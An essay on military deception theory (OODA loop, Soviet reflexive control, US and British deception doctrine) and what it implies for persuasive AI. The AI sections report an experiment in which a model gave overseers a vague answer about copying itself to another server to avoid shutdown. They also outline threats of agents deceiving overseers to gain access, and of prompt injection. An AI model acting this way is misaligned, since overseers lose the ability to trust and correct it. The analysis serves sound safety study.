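# Military theories of shaping an adversary's decisions, and what they imply about persuasive AI

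## What does it mean to shape an opponent's decision?

Armies try to beat an opponent by force, and they also try to influence what the opponent chooses to do. In April 1862, during the American Civil War, the Union general George McClellan was advancing on Richmond, the Confederate capital, with a larger army than the one in his way. He already believed that he faced a strong enemy. His Confederate opponent, John Magruder, encouraged that belief, according to the US Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019). McClellan halted in front of Yorktown and spent about a month preparing a siege. Nobody forced him to halt. He chose to, based on the evidence he had, and in doing so he did what Magruder needed him to do.

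Shaping an opponent's decision means getting him to choose, by his own judgment, an action that serves the other side. The target is the person, group or machine whose decision the influencer wants to steer. Force, by contrast, removes the target's options whatever he thinks. Soldiers and intelligence officers have written a lot about steering decisions. American and British planners have manuals for it, and Soviet theorists developed reflexive control, which means giving an opponent grounds that lead him to reach for himself the decision you have chosen. The best-known attempt to steer a decision is probably the Allied effort in 1944 to keep German attention on the Pas de Calais and away from Normandy. This literature has a new use now that AI systems write, converse and act on people's behalf, and people can try to deceive those systems too.

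### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, whether or not the communication is honest. Manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, such as fear, fatigue or a habit of judging by first impressions. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief in order to gain from what the target then does. Coercion uses threats to make every option except one unbearable, though the target still decides.

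Writers on AI draw the boundaries a little differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which includes deception. It excludes coercion because a person can, at least in theory, resist being persuaded. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive language models, uses nearly the same scheme.

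This suits conversations with chatbots better than war. An intelligence analyst who receives a good forgery may reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion, because the evidence is false. Manipulation doesn't require falsehood, because playing on someone's emotions need not give them a false belief, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out. Deception and manipulation overlap, but each can occur without the other.

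Deception also does not require a lie. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, counts both hiding what is real and showing what is false as deception. It also cites Daniel and Herbig (1982), who distinguish lying, which concerns what the liar does, from deception, which concerns the effect on the receiver. On that view, a true report can deceive if it is released at the right moment.

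A single military plan may use all four kinds of influence. For example, a general who has surrounded a town might want its commander to surrender before a relief column arrives. He sends the commander accurate figures for the town's remaining food, which is honest persuasion. He lights campfires for regiments he does not have, which is deception. He makes his offer on the fourth night of noise, when the commander has hardly slept, which is manipulation. He threatens to shell the town at dawn if the commander refuses, which is coercion. If the commander surrenders, probably neither he nor a historian could tell afterwards which of these led him to do so.

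### From seeing to believing to doing

US Army planners treat a deception as a chain they call "see-think-do". The target sees or detects something, draws a conclusion from it, and acts or holds back because of that conclusion. Planners work through the chain in reverse. They start with the action they want, work out what the target would have to believe to take it, and then choose what to show him and what to hide. One of the Army manual's sample objectives specifies an action and a period of time, but no belief. It is to make the enemy hold his armoured reserve where it cannot interfere with an attack during the first 36 hours.

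An opponent can see the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and an influencer can exploit this. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest while the Germans jammed British radar to cover them. The jamming would ordinarily have been a warning in itself, but the Germans had been jamming the radar at the same time every day, and the operators had come to blame the atmosphere. They therefore didn't treat the jamming as a warning on the day of the escape.

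A commander may believe what the deceiver intended and still not act on it. He may be convinced that the attack will come in the north but leave his reserve in the south because it has no fuel or because his superior overrules him. The Department of the Army therefore tells planners that producing a belief is not enough, and that the plan must lead to a specific decision to act or not to act. A target can also do what the deceiver wants without firmly believing anything false. Ambiguity deception adds credible alternatives so that the target cannot tell which is true, and it works if he delays for as long as the deceiver needs.

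An operation therefore succeeds only if the target acts as intended, but it is hard to prove that the operation caused the action. McClellan halted, as Magruder wished, but a cautious general might have halted anyway. The influencer faces the same difficulty during the operation and needs feedback, meaning evidence that the target received, believed and acted on a message. The National Research Council describes a simple way to get it, which it connects with the CIA officer J.J. Angleton. A false informant feeds stories to the target's intelligence service from outside, while a mole inside the service reports how its officers react. The deceiver can then adjust the next story to fit what the target believes or would like to believe.

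Research on AI persuasion has concentrated on beliefs rather than decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, studies of AI's influence on beliefs generally ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read AI-generated text or talk with an AI system. A change in their answers is evidence that their beliefs changed, but researchers would need a separate measurement to find out whether people would vote, pay or give an order differently.

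### Boyd's loop

The chain describes a single act of influence, but in a conflict both sides decide repeatedly, each reacting to what has just happened. The usual model of this is the "OODA loop" of John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force pilot and military theorist, named after the initials of its four steps. A decision-maker observes the situation, orients himself (makes sense of what he has observed), decides on a response and acts. His action changes the situation, and he observes again. Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s but drew the diagram only in the early 1990s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about his work.

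In the diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation has five parts: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that bring them together. Arrows run from orientation back to observation and forward to action, bypassing the step marked "decision". The arrows mean that what a person already thinks affects what he notices, and that some of his responses follow without a deliberate choice.

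Influence can enter at every step:

- At observation, the influencer can hide things, stage them or jam the sensors that would detect them.
- At orientation, he can supply evidence that suits the target's preconceptions, the beliefs the target already holds and tends to read new evidence into.
- At decision, he can change the options with a threat, an offer or a deadline.
- After the action, he can control what the target learns about its results.

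INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010), an article from a professional society for operations research, treats the rule that the shorter loop always wins as an oversimplification of Boyd's work, though people often reduce his work to it. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* gives an example in which one side runs through its loop faster than its opponent but in the wrong direction. It acts to its opponent's advantage and then meets threatening events that it did not see coming. A target whose orientation is wrong gains little from speed and may reach the mistake sooner. The loop is a sketch that helps to locate an attempt at influence, but it does not measure how likely the attempt is to work.

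### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns in how people use language. Developers train it on text, often hundreds of billions of words or more, and then train it further, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The model can then answer questions, argue a case or imitate somebody's style.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. Most are built around a language model, which developers connect to tools such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer. A user typically states the goal in ordinary words, and the agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and plans again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act, with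 direct effects on the agent's surroundings, as the important difference from earlier generative AI. The agent's cycle of planning, acting and checking resembles Boyd's loop, and an adversary can try to mislead the agent at much the same points where it would try to mislead a human commander.

Words like "deliberately" and "believe" are hard to apply to machines. Jones and Bergen note that researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and they use behaviour to identify what they call strategic deception. A system deceives strategically if it can produce true output when instructions or rewards favour that, but selectively produces misleading output when they favour deception. A model that gets a fact wrong can also mislead people, but its error does not depend on any incentive.

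### Three threats

A threat model specifies who could cause harm, to whom, by what means, and what the harm would be. AI companies use threat models to decide which capabilities to watch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability, that there must be an identifiable causal pathway from it to a severe harm. Saying only that AI is persuasive does not meet that standard, because it leaves out the target and the harm. Three threat models specify both.

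| Threat | Who acts | Against whom | By what means | With what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI agents to influence others | A government, a political group or criminals | Officials, voters, private persons | Tailored messages, false identities, long conversations | The target makes a decision that serves the user of the agent |
| An AI agent influences people for goals of its own | The agent | Its users, developers or overseers | Selective reports, false statements, emotional appeals | People grant it access or freedom they would otherwise refuse |
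| An AI system is the target | A person or another AI agent | A system that advises people or acts for them | Hidden instructions, false data | The system takes a wrong action or misinforms those who rely on it |

Researchers call the deliberate use of AI to cause harm "misuse". There are recorded examples of people using AI to change political opinions or to obtain money and sensitive information. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or that it works better than human-written material.

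An agent that pursues goals of its own is a case of misalignment, where harm arises without any harmful intent by the user. The same report describes an experiment with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3. The researchers told the model to protect its goal whatever happened, then gave it messages implying that its managers planned to shut it down and replace it. When a supposed manager asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, the model gave a vague answer, having reasoned that admitting what it had done could lead to another attempt to shut it down. This is evidence that a model with a goal can deceive its overseers to protect that goal. It is weaker evidence about goals of the model's own, because the researchers had told it to protect its goal.

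AI systems become targets whenever they can read or respond to outside material. Casper and colleagues list defences against prompt injection among their research priorities. Prompt injection manipulates an agent through hidden instructions, for example in a web page it reads. Military systems face a related problem. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, an article for the US Army War College, White (2026) argues that AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action, in which an algorithm forecasts an event and triggers a response once its confidence passes a set threshold. White warns that such tools remain open to deception. An adversary who learned to push the confidence over the threshold could choose when the system responds.

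The threats can also combine. A government might use AI agents to plant false reports for the AI system that summarises intelligence for a foreign minister. The minister is then the target, and the summarising system is a channel through which information reaches him.

### Which decisions would make it catastrophic

Most influence does limited damage even when it succeeds. Influence would be catastrophic if it changed a decision with vast, irreversible consequences, such as whether to go to war or who controls the most powerful AI systems.

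Often only a few people make such decisions. The Department of the Army defines the target of a deception as the decision-maker with the authority to take the action the planner wants, and normally regards the enemy's intelligence service as a route to that person. The size of the audience is therefore a poor guide to the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies that investigated AI-powered influence operations found little evidence that people widely shared the content. This is somewhat reassuring about mass propaganda, but it has little bearing on a campaign aimed at one head of government, a handful of advisers and the software used to prepare their briefings. Audience size matters more when many people make the decision, as in an election, but even then an influence operation needs to sway only enough voters to change the result.

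## How is the Soviet theory of reflexive control supposed to work?

The theory came out of the First Computer Centre of the Soviet Ministry of Defence, where the mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre worked in the early 1960s. The centre was looking for ways to optimise decisions, and his colleagues relied on game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an opponent who is also choosing. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986) describes a different system that Lefebvre proposed in 1963. One unit would simulate his own side's decisions, another the adversary's, and a third would make the choice.

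Critics objected that a sound decision must guarantee a tolerable result whatever the enemy does. Lefebvre replied that a commander could steer the enemy's choice. An enemy commander bases his decisions on information about the ground, his own troops and the troops facing him. An opponent who can shape that information can lead him to calculate that a decision is best for his own side when it is actually best for the opponent.

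In 1964 Lefebvre added a notation for tracking who holds which view. Slightly simplified, P is the situation, Py is the situation as Y sees it, and Pyx is X's idea of how Y sees it. In the simplest kind of reflexive control, X works out what picture of the situation he wants Y to hold (Pyx) and then gets Y to hold it (Py). X can also try to plant Y's goal, his doctrine (the rule that takes him from a picture and a goal to a decision) or the decision itself, and the same indices apply to each.

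The KGB and the army took an interest in Lefebvre's work. A KGB agent named Panov wrote a classified report on it in 1968, and Lefebvre said that the whole subject became secret shortly afterwards. Books by Tarakanov in 1974 and by Druzhinin and Kontorov in 1976 nevertheless discussed it for military readers. Lefebvre later moved to the United States, where Chotikul questioned him, so the claim that Soviet leaders valued the theory enough to keep it secret comes partly from its inventor.

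Yüksel (2023), in *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, dates the start of serious military attention much later, to the early 1990s. Some of the disagreement may be about terminology. Thomas (2004), in *Russia’s Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, explains that Major General M. D. Ionov was writing on the subject in the 1970s but called it "control of the enemy" because no Soviet military encyclopaedia listed the term "reflexive control". A search for that term would therefore miss his work.

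### Giving the opponent his reasons

Most English-language writers on reflexive control rely on the work of Thomas, an American analyst. His definition covers partners as well as opponents, but the target's decision has to be voluntary. The word "reflexive" is misleading in English because it suggests a knee-jerk reaction. Kamphuis, a Dutch officer, points out that the reflex is the controller's ability to imitate the opponent's reasoning and so predict what the opponent will do.

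Suppose an attacker has to cross a river and can only cross at a bridge or a ford. The defender has a single reserve and can put it at one of them. The attacker wants to use the ford, so he wants the reserve at the bridge.

The attacker starts by building a model of the defender's filter, the stable set of concepts, experience and habits through which the defender sorts information. Colonel S. Leonenko, who set out the idea in 1995, thought a commander uses his filter to separate useful information from useless and true from false. According to Thomas, a model of the filter should include the opponent's favourite ways of fighting and a psychological portrait drawn from his biography, habits and weaknesses. The attacker might learn from earlier battles that this defender distrusts prisoners, trusts intercepted radio signals, and judges the size of a force by how much it transmits.

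That last habit is the weak link, because it lets false or selected evidence pass as sound. To give the defender grounds for the decision he wants, the attacker sends a few radio operators to the bridge and has them transmit like a division headquarters. He uses radio signals rather than a prisoner with a planted story because the defender would dismiss the story. The defender hears the signals, concludes that the main force is opposite the bridge, and moves his reserve there. Having reached the conclusion himself, he is likely to defend it as his own.

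The evidence has to fit what the target already thinks plausible. Chotikul says the same of Soviet military deception in general, which had to match both the enemy's strategic assumptions and his view of Soviet doctrine. So the method is better at pushing a target further in a direction he already finds reasonable than at getting him to change direction.

### Degrees of reflexion

The defender may also be modelling the attacker, and Leonenko counted these layers of modelling as degrees of reflexion. A side that ignores its opponent has degree zero. A side that models its opponent but assumes the opponent is ignoring it has degree one. A side that allows for an opponent of degree one has degree two, and so on.

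In a version of the example without the radio operators, the road over the bridge is shorter and the defender's reserve has its depot beside the ford. An attacker of degree zero takes the bridge because the road is shorter. An attacker of degree one also takes the bridge, but because he expects the defender to leave the reserve at its depot. An attacker of degree two expects the defender to have foreseen an advance along the shorter road and moved the reserve to the bridge, so he crosses at the ford. Whether he is right depends on how the defender actually reasoned.

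| Defender's degree | Defender's reasoning | Where the reserve is | What happens to the attacker at the ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "The depot is at the ford." | Ford | He meets the reserve |
| 1 | "He will take the shorter road." | Bridge | He crosses unopposed |
| 2 | "He thinks I will stay at the depot, so he will take the bridge." | Bridge | He crosses unopposed |
| 3 | "He thinks I have moved to the bridge, so he will take the ford." | Ford | He meets the reserve |

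In the table, the attacker loses both to the cleverest defender and to the one who did not think about him at all. Soviet and Russian writers tended to claim that the side with the higher degree has the advantage, and Chotikul warns that underestimating the enemy's degree is harmful. Overestimating it can do just as much harm. The attacker needs a correct estimate of the defender's degree, even if his own is high.

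A defender who takes the radio operators' signals at face value sends his reserve to the bridge, but one who suspects a deception asks why anyone would want him to look there, and sends it to the ford. The same signals can produce opposite decisions, and in the second case they reveal the plan. The American analyst Clifford Reid sorted Soviet writing on reflexive control into ten categories. One of them covers this situation, where the opponent being controlled is himself using reflexive control.

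When Chotikul asked, Lefebvre rated American society at zero and Soviet society at one and rising. It is hard to see how anyone would measure this, and a single commander may be nothing like his country's average.

Chotikul reports that Soviet experimenters found reflexive control could work without feedback where feedback was too difficult or expensive to arrange. That may hold if the attacker's model of the opponent is very good. But an attacker who gets no feedback cannot tell which row of the table describes his situation, which is what he most needs to know.

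### What a mistake costs

F. Chausov, a Russian naval captain, tried to quantify the danger in 1999. His measure, which Thomas reproduces, is a plan's estimated guaranteed effectiveness minus its estimated situational effectiveness. Guaranteed effectiveness is the least the plan will achieve whatever the enemy does. Situational effectiveness is what it will achieve if events go as the commander expects.

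Suppose ten battalions set out for the ford. Nine get across if the reserve is at the bridge, but only two do if it is waiting at the ford. The guaranteed figure is 2 and the situational figure is 9, so the result is 2 − 9 = −7. The commander has staked those seven battalions on his opponent behaving as predicted. Lefebvre's critics would have preferred a plan that gets five battalions across in either case, which would score zero.

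Chausov's figure shows how much depends on the prediction, but it does not include an estimate of how likely the opponent is to detect the scheme. Ionov warned that the enemy may discover it and respond with control measures of his own, and that better reconnaissance makes exposure more likely. Exposure can be worse than failure alone, because an opponent who recognises a false signal may work out what it was meant to protect.

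### Ionov's four methods

In 1995 Ionov published a kind of checklist for commanders, with four ways to get an opponent to make the decision the commander wants. Reid lists ten categories, and Colonel S. A. Komov compiled a list of eleven mechanisms in 1997. Most of the entries in these two lists fit under Ionov's headings, though some would fit under more than one.

**Pressure** changes what the opponent thinks he can risk doing. A government raises the alert level of its forces, tests a weapon or issues an ultimatum, and the other side drops a plan that now looks too dangerous. Ionov also suggests methods other than threats, such as giving powers to an irresponsible person, so that the enemy has to allow for irrational acts, and showing mercy to an enemy's ally that has stopped fighting, which presumably encourages the remaining allies to consider doing the same. Komov's "deterrence" (an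 impression of insurmountable superiority) and "paralysis" (a perceived threat to a vital interest or weak spot) are also forms of pressure, as is Reid's idea of creating a goal for the opponent by making a threat to which he must rationally respond. Much of this is coercion, and the information it conveys may be true.

**False information about the situation** is the most familiar method and includes the most tricks. An army can build mock installations where it is weak, hide its strength where it is strong, or pretend to lose important documents so that the enemy finds them. Komov's "distraction" invents a threat to the enemy's flank or rear, and his "pacification" passes off preparations for an attack as routine training. His "exhaustion" gets the enemy to wear himself out on useless operations before the real fight. Several of Reid's categories differ only in whether the false picture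 shows the situation, one's own view of it, or one's own goal. His example of a false goal is a basketball player's feint, in which the defender reads the player's body correctly and goes the wrong way.

Ionov's third method is to influence the enemy's decision procedure, which he calls the enemy's algorithm. For example, an army can publish a deliberately distorted doctrine, so that enemy staff officers who study it form false expectations and misread accurate reports about that army. Reid lists the same device, along with control over an opponent whose doctrine is game theory. Such an opponent may be easier to steer than he supposes, since changing what looks guaranteed can change the choice of anyone who always takes the best guaranteed result. Komov adds "suggestion", which works through the enemy's legal, moral or ideological commitments, and "division", which persuades one member of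 a coalition to act against the interests of the rest.

The remaining method is to **change the time available**. A surprise attack forces the enemy to decide before he has finished thinking. A subtler way is to give him background information on a similar earlier conflict, so that his staff recognise the pattern, assume they know what comes next and decide in haste. Komov's "overload", a flood of conflicting messages, can instead delay a decision while the staff sort through them. None of Reid's categories deals with time.

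Some of these entries fit the definition poorly. Ionov's third method includes strikes on the enemy's control systems and on key figures, but killing a commander does not give him grounds for a decision. Soviet theorists called such cases destructive reflexive control, which paralyses or destroys the enemy's ability to decide. Chotikul distinguishes this from constructive reflexive control, which leads the enemy to a particular decision. But including the destructive kind makes the theory cover most of what armies do to each other's headquarters, and the interesting part, the opponent who freely reasons his way to your conclusion, becomes one case among many.

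### Is it different from deception, and does anyone still use it?

Lefebvre did not distinguish reflexive control from deception. Klarić and Mandić, in *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, quote a 1967 passage in which he treats provocation, lying and deception as results of reflexive control. Thomas remarks that the first seven of Reid's ten categories are essentially principles of deception. Kolesnyk (2019), in *On Reflexive Control*, goes further and argues that reflexive control is impossible without false information.

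That last claim is too strong. Ionov's list includes a demonstration of real strength, and a 2006 Russian article quoted in Thomas's *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (2019) allows for information that is partly true. *Russian Information Warfare* (2018) says instead that reflexive control goes a step beyond disinformation because it aims at the adversary's decision. But American deception planners who use the "see-think-do" chain also begin with the action they want the adversary to take. The Soviet theory's narrower contribution is to treat truth, threats and lies as tools of a single method and to explicitly consider what the opponent thinks you are thinking, though a good deception officer would probably do both without using the theory's terms.

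It is disputed whether Russian officers still plan in these terms. Thomas argued in 2019 that they do, and that ignoring the concept makes it easier for the Russians to control you. His evidence includes definitions dating from 2011 to 2014 in a Russian compilation of military terms, and a 2017 article by Chausov in a naval journal. He also cites a 2011 Russian Ministry of Defence document that defines information war partly as forcing a state to take decisions in its opponents' interests. That passage resembles reflexive control but does not use the term, and its wording could describe almost any form of coercion.

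Kamphuis reports an opposing view from Keir Giles, a researcher who has written for the NATO Defense College, that the phrase is no longer current in Russian sources and that "perception management" has partly replaced it. Kamphuis sides with Thomas, arguing that the Soviet idea is older than Western thinking on information operations and aims to control perceptions rather than only manage them. Neither point shows that Russians still use the term. Kamphuis also says that he does not read Russian and relied on Thomas's studies instead of the originals, so his support is not independent evidence. Giles himself has kept the term, using it in the title of *Russian reflexive control*, a 2018 report he wrote with Sherr and Seaboyer for the Canadian defence research agency.

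Yüksel, who reviewed 43 articles from the Russian journal *Military Thought*, calls the concept "elusive" and notes that traditionalists in the Russian military criticised its introduction as part of information warfare. Lefebvre's idea has since acquired other names. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, now writes of Russian "cognitive warfare", in which Moscow tries to establish premises from which its opponents will reason to conclusions that benefit Russia.

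The printed record shows that Russian officers continued to discuss reflexive control for decades and thought it worth teaching, but it is weaker evidence of what their headquarters do. In 2015 two Russian authors, Kazakov and Kirishin, argued that the army should develop a special force to study opponents and advise commanders on how to steer them, which suggests that the army did not already have one.

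### Control that people notice only afterwards

The most quoted success of reflexive control happened in Moscow in October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building and for days nobody could get them out. As Thomas tells it, on the day of a huge demonstration in their support, the police let protesters overrun one of their communication posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers of the interior ministry discussed an imminent assault. One kept telling the other to get "the Chechen", and to kill him if necessary. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of parliament, was a Chechen. Within minutes he and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and told the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin his justification for acting against them.

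The source of this story is one lieutenant of the interior ministry, who told it to Thomas in Moscow in 1994, and the story credits his own ministry. It does not establish that Khasbulatov or Rutskoi heard the broadcast, or that they went outside because of it. They had an immense crowd at their door and their own reasons to use it. Expecting an assault does not explain their decision especially well either, since it might have made them want to keep the crowd around them for protection, though perhaps they wanted to strike first. Kamphuis retells the episode as established fact, citing Thomas, so a reader who met it in both places could easily mistake one witness for two.

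The other favourite example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to build defences against nuclear missiles. Thomas writes that some Russians believe it was a classic case of reflexive control, in which Moscow exhausted its economy trying to keep pace with real or advertised American progress. For this to be true, American leaders must have intended the Soviet Union to overspend, and Soviet leaders must have believed in the programme and spent heavily because of it. The fact that some Russians believe this isn't evidence for any of these steps. The United States could also have wanted missile defences to protect itself from missiles. Some of the same Russians later wondered whether the whole idea of information warfare was another American trap to make them waste money, which suggests that someone who thinks this way can see a possible plot in almost anything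 an opponent does.

Western writers also attribute events to Russian reflexive control. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* credits it with keeping the United States and its European allies largely passive after Russia moved against Ukraine in 2014. But they may have been passive because they feared a wider war or disagreed among themselves, and they might have stayed passive even if Moscow had conveyed nothing. The term is also used too broadly to explain much about any one case. King, in *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars*, applies it to events from the Second Chechen War to the 2016 American election, and in 2019 Thomas applied it to a phishing email that wrecked the computers of opposition supporters.

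De Kievit, another Dutch writer, sorted Russian actions around the 2022 invasion of Ukraine under Komov's mechanisms, and had to add a twelfth, "disruption", to cover cyberattacks and jamming. De Kievit did this after the event, and often inferred an action's purpose from its apparent effect, though de Kievit also records failures. Russian propaganda tried to turn Ukrainians against their government and discourage them from volunteering to fight, but civilians in the south dug trenches against the invaders, and Ukrainian forces had to turn volunteers away because they did not have enough weapons.

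Failures matter because an attempt can easily appear to succeed by chance. In the river example, the reserve can stand in only two places. If a hundred attackers each tried a feint that no defender noticed, and the defenders chose at random, about fifty attackers would find the reserve where they wanted it. Each of those fifty could give a convincing account of how the feint exploited a weak link in the defender's filter. The other fifty would be less likely to write about their attempts. To distinguish control from luck, a researcher would need a record of the intended decision written before the event, some evidence that the message reached the target and influenced his decision, and a count of failed attempts.

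## What rules do British and American deception planners follow?

In December 1940 General Archibald Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, summoned an officer named Dudley Clarke to Cairo to run deception against the Italians. Wavell had only antiquated forces to cover East Africa, Greece, Iraq and the Egyptian desert, according to Diamond, writing for the Warfare History Network. Clarke's first plan was to make the Italians expect an invasion of Somaliland while the British prepared to attack Eritrea, to the north. The Italians believed it, but they didn't send troops to Somaliland, as Clarke had counted on them to do. Instead they withdrew the troops they had there into Eritrea, the real target.

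Clarke learned from this to start from what he wanted the enemy to do, not from what he wanted him to think, and he taught this to other deception officers during the war. A commander who expects an attack on a weak position may reinforce it or decide that it isn't worth holding, so the belief Clarke had planted was compatible with either choice. To predict which one the Italians would make, he needed to know how they got from a picture of the situation to a decision. Lefebvre later called this an opponent's doctrine.

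### Planning backwards

American planners have turned this lesson into a procedure that works through the see-think-do chain in reverse. *Deception* (Monroe, 2012), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, lists the planning steps as do, think, see. The U.S. Army's 2019 deception manual calls the action planners want the target to take the "deception objective" and the belief meant to prompt it the "desired perception". It calls the signs the target will detect "observables" and the channels that carry them to him "conduits".

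If Clarke had worked this way, his objective would have been to move Italian troops from Eritrea to Somaliland, and he would then have asked what belief would make them go. A threat they thought they could defeat might have worked, but one that looked overwhelming gave them a reason to leave Somaliland.

The planner also writes a "deception story", which should read like the enemy's own intelligence estimate. This helps because the planner knows the real plan and can easily forget how little of it the enemy can see. Some signs will contradict the story, such as bridging equipment parked near the real crossing. The planner can hide these signs, disable the sensor that would detect them, or accept the risk.

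Bad timing can ruin an otherwise convincing plan. Suppose an attack will begin at six on Friday morning and the enemy's reserve needs 12 hours to move to the wrong place. His scouts take six hours to report, his analysts take a day, and he takes another 12 hours to decide. That makes 54 hours, so the false signs must be visible by midnight on Tuesday. If they appear on Thursday, the enemy may believe them all and still have his reserve in the right place when the attack comes.

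The U.S. Army uses "filter" for any person or office that condenses or slants information on its way to the target, such as an intelligence officer who reduces forty reports to a page. In the Soviet theory, the filter is in the target's own mind. An American planner has to allow for both, because a sign that would impress the general has no effect if a captain leaves it out of the summary.

Clarke's lesson has one official exception. The Army also uses deception to protect secrets, aiming to confuse a foreign intelligence service rather than prompt a specific action from the enemy. Such deception is harder to judge because the planner has no chosen action to look for afterwards.

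Monroe reviewed US Army doctrine from the early twentieth century onwards and found that the Army went from emphasising deception to ignoring it and back. He attributes this mainly to an American preference for wearing the enemy down by destruction and to changes in the perceived balance of power. Rein (2018), in *Weaving the Tangled Web*, a collection of case studies from the Army's press, similarly observes that weaker powers tend to favour deception.

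### Hiding the real and showing the false

J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, two Americans who studied deception, argued that you can distort what an opponent perceives only by hiding something real or showing something false. They divided each into three methods.

| Type | Method | What the deceiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Masking | Keeps the thing from being noticed | Nets over a gun position |
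| Hiding | Repackaging | Makes it look like something else | A canvas frame that turns a tank into a lorry |
| Hiding | Dazzling | Makes it hard to pick out | A flood of false radar echoes |
| Showing | Mimicking | Copies the signs of a real thing | A few radio operators who transmit like a headquarters |
| Showing | Inventing | Makes a new thing that looks real | Logs painted black to resemble cannon |
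| Showing | Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | A small attack on another sector |

Most plans need both types. A dummy division in the north achieves little if the enemy can see the real one in the south.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, tested how well hiding works by itself. They built software agents that travel across a map to one of several possible destinations while trying to conceal which. One agent considers only moves that bring it closer to its goal and chooses the one that leaves an observer most uncertain. Another mixes sensible moves with apparently irrational ones. When 69 people tried to estimate where the agents were going, they identified the true goal less reliably than for an honest agent, even though they were on their guard. The second agent hid its goal better than the first but took less efficient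 routes.

Both agents' goals became easier to infer as they travelled. Liu and colleagues draw on earlier work by Masters and Sardina, who showed that every route has a last deceptive point. After that point, the agent is so close to its goal that deception no longer gains anything, and it should go straight there.

An invasion force must eventually load its ships and head for a particular coast, and these moves help reveal its plan. Planners therefore leave the revealing moves as late as they can and keep the deception going for as long as possible. If an operation needs new maps, a stock of fuel and a bombardment of the landing beach, the maps and fuel can come early because they would serve an attack anywhere along the coast. The bombardment gives away the landing place, so it comes last unless the attacker bombards other beaches as well.

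### Starting from what the target expects

The rule about revealing moves comes from *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a 1980 study for the CIA. The U.S. Army manual still reproduced most of the study's rules nearly forty years later. The title is apt, because some of the rules rest on calculations or on success rates from past battles, and others mainly on anecdotes.

Magruder's principle, the best-known rule, is that it is easier to get a target to keep a belief he already has than to give him a new one. It is named after the Confederate general who held up McClellan at Yorktown. The usual psychological explanation is that people look for evidence that supports their opinions and resist giving them up. But the principle would hold even for a perfectly rational target. Suppose a commander thinks an attack is four times as likely to come in the north as in the south. He then receives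 a report that is twice as likely to appear if the attack is coming in the south. He should still think the north twice as likely as the south. A deceiver can therefore keep him expecting an attack in the north despite a few leaks, but would need much stronger evidence than this report to make him expect one in the south.

The principle depends on knowing what the target believes, which planners can easily get wrong. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies had good evidence from intercepted messages that Hitler and his senior advisers expected an invasion at the Pas de Calais. Rein calls Magruder's principle the closest thing to an enduring rule of military deception. He also thinks planners should apply it to themselves by asking which of their own assumptions an enemy could use.

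Deceivers can also create the expectation they later exploit. In conditioning, they repeat a harmless pattern until the target stops reacting to it, as the Germans did when they jammed British radar at the same hour every day. The U.S. Army gives another example from 1973, when Egypt mobilised reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel. Someone extrapolating from those alarms would have put the chance that the next one was real at about 4%. That method is reasonable for events like earthquakes, but it fails against an opponent who chooses when each alarm happens and whether it is real.

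The same part of the manual describes a tendency to generalise from very few cases, which psychologists call the law of small numbers. Planners can exploit this by showing a target only a handful of signs, which can be enough to make him form a conclusion. Conditioning needs many repetitions, but it has a different purpose, which is to make the target slow to notice change, especially when it is gradual.

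How the target gets the evidence also affects whether he believes it. People tend to trust information they have worked for, so planners try to make the target find the clue himself or piece it together from several sources. A complete war plan that arrives by luck looks suspicious. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft got lost and landed near Malines in Belgium, carrying officers with genuine secret plans for an attack on Belgium and Holland. The officers tried to burn the papers but failed. According to the U.S. Army, the Belgians thought the plans were a deception because they could not believe the Germans would be so careless.

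Even on that account, the case shows only that a target may dismiss true evidence that comes too easily. It is no evidence that he would have believed a forgery that was harder to get. And if a planner makes the clue too hard to find, the target may never notice it.

Planners also try to lie as little as possible and build most of the story from real events, because the target might check any false item against other evidence. For example, a real exercise can support a false account of where the troops will go next. The target can verify almost everything he sees, which makes the one part he can't verify seem more plausible.

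### How many channels must agree?

Deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels for confirming the real situation, but the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the story. This rule is named after R. V. Jones, a British physicist who worked on scientific intelligence during the war. The CIA study calls it Jones's lemma, and the U.S. Army calls it Jones' dilemma.

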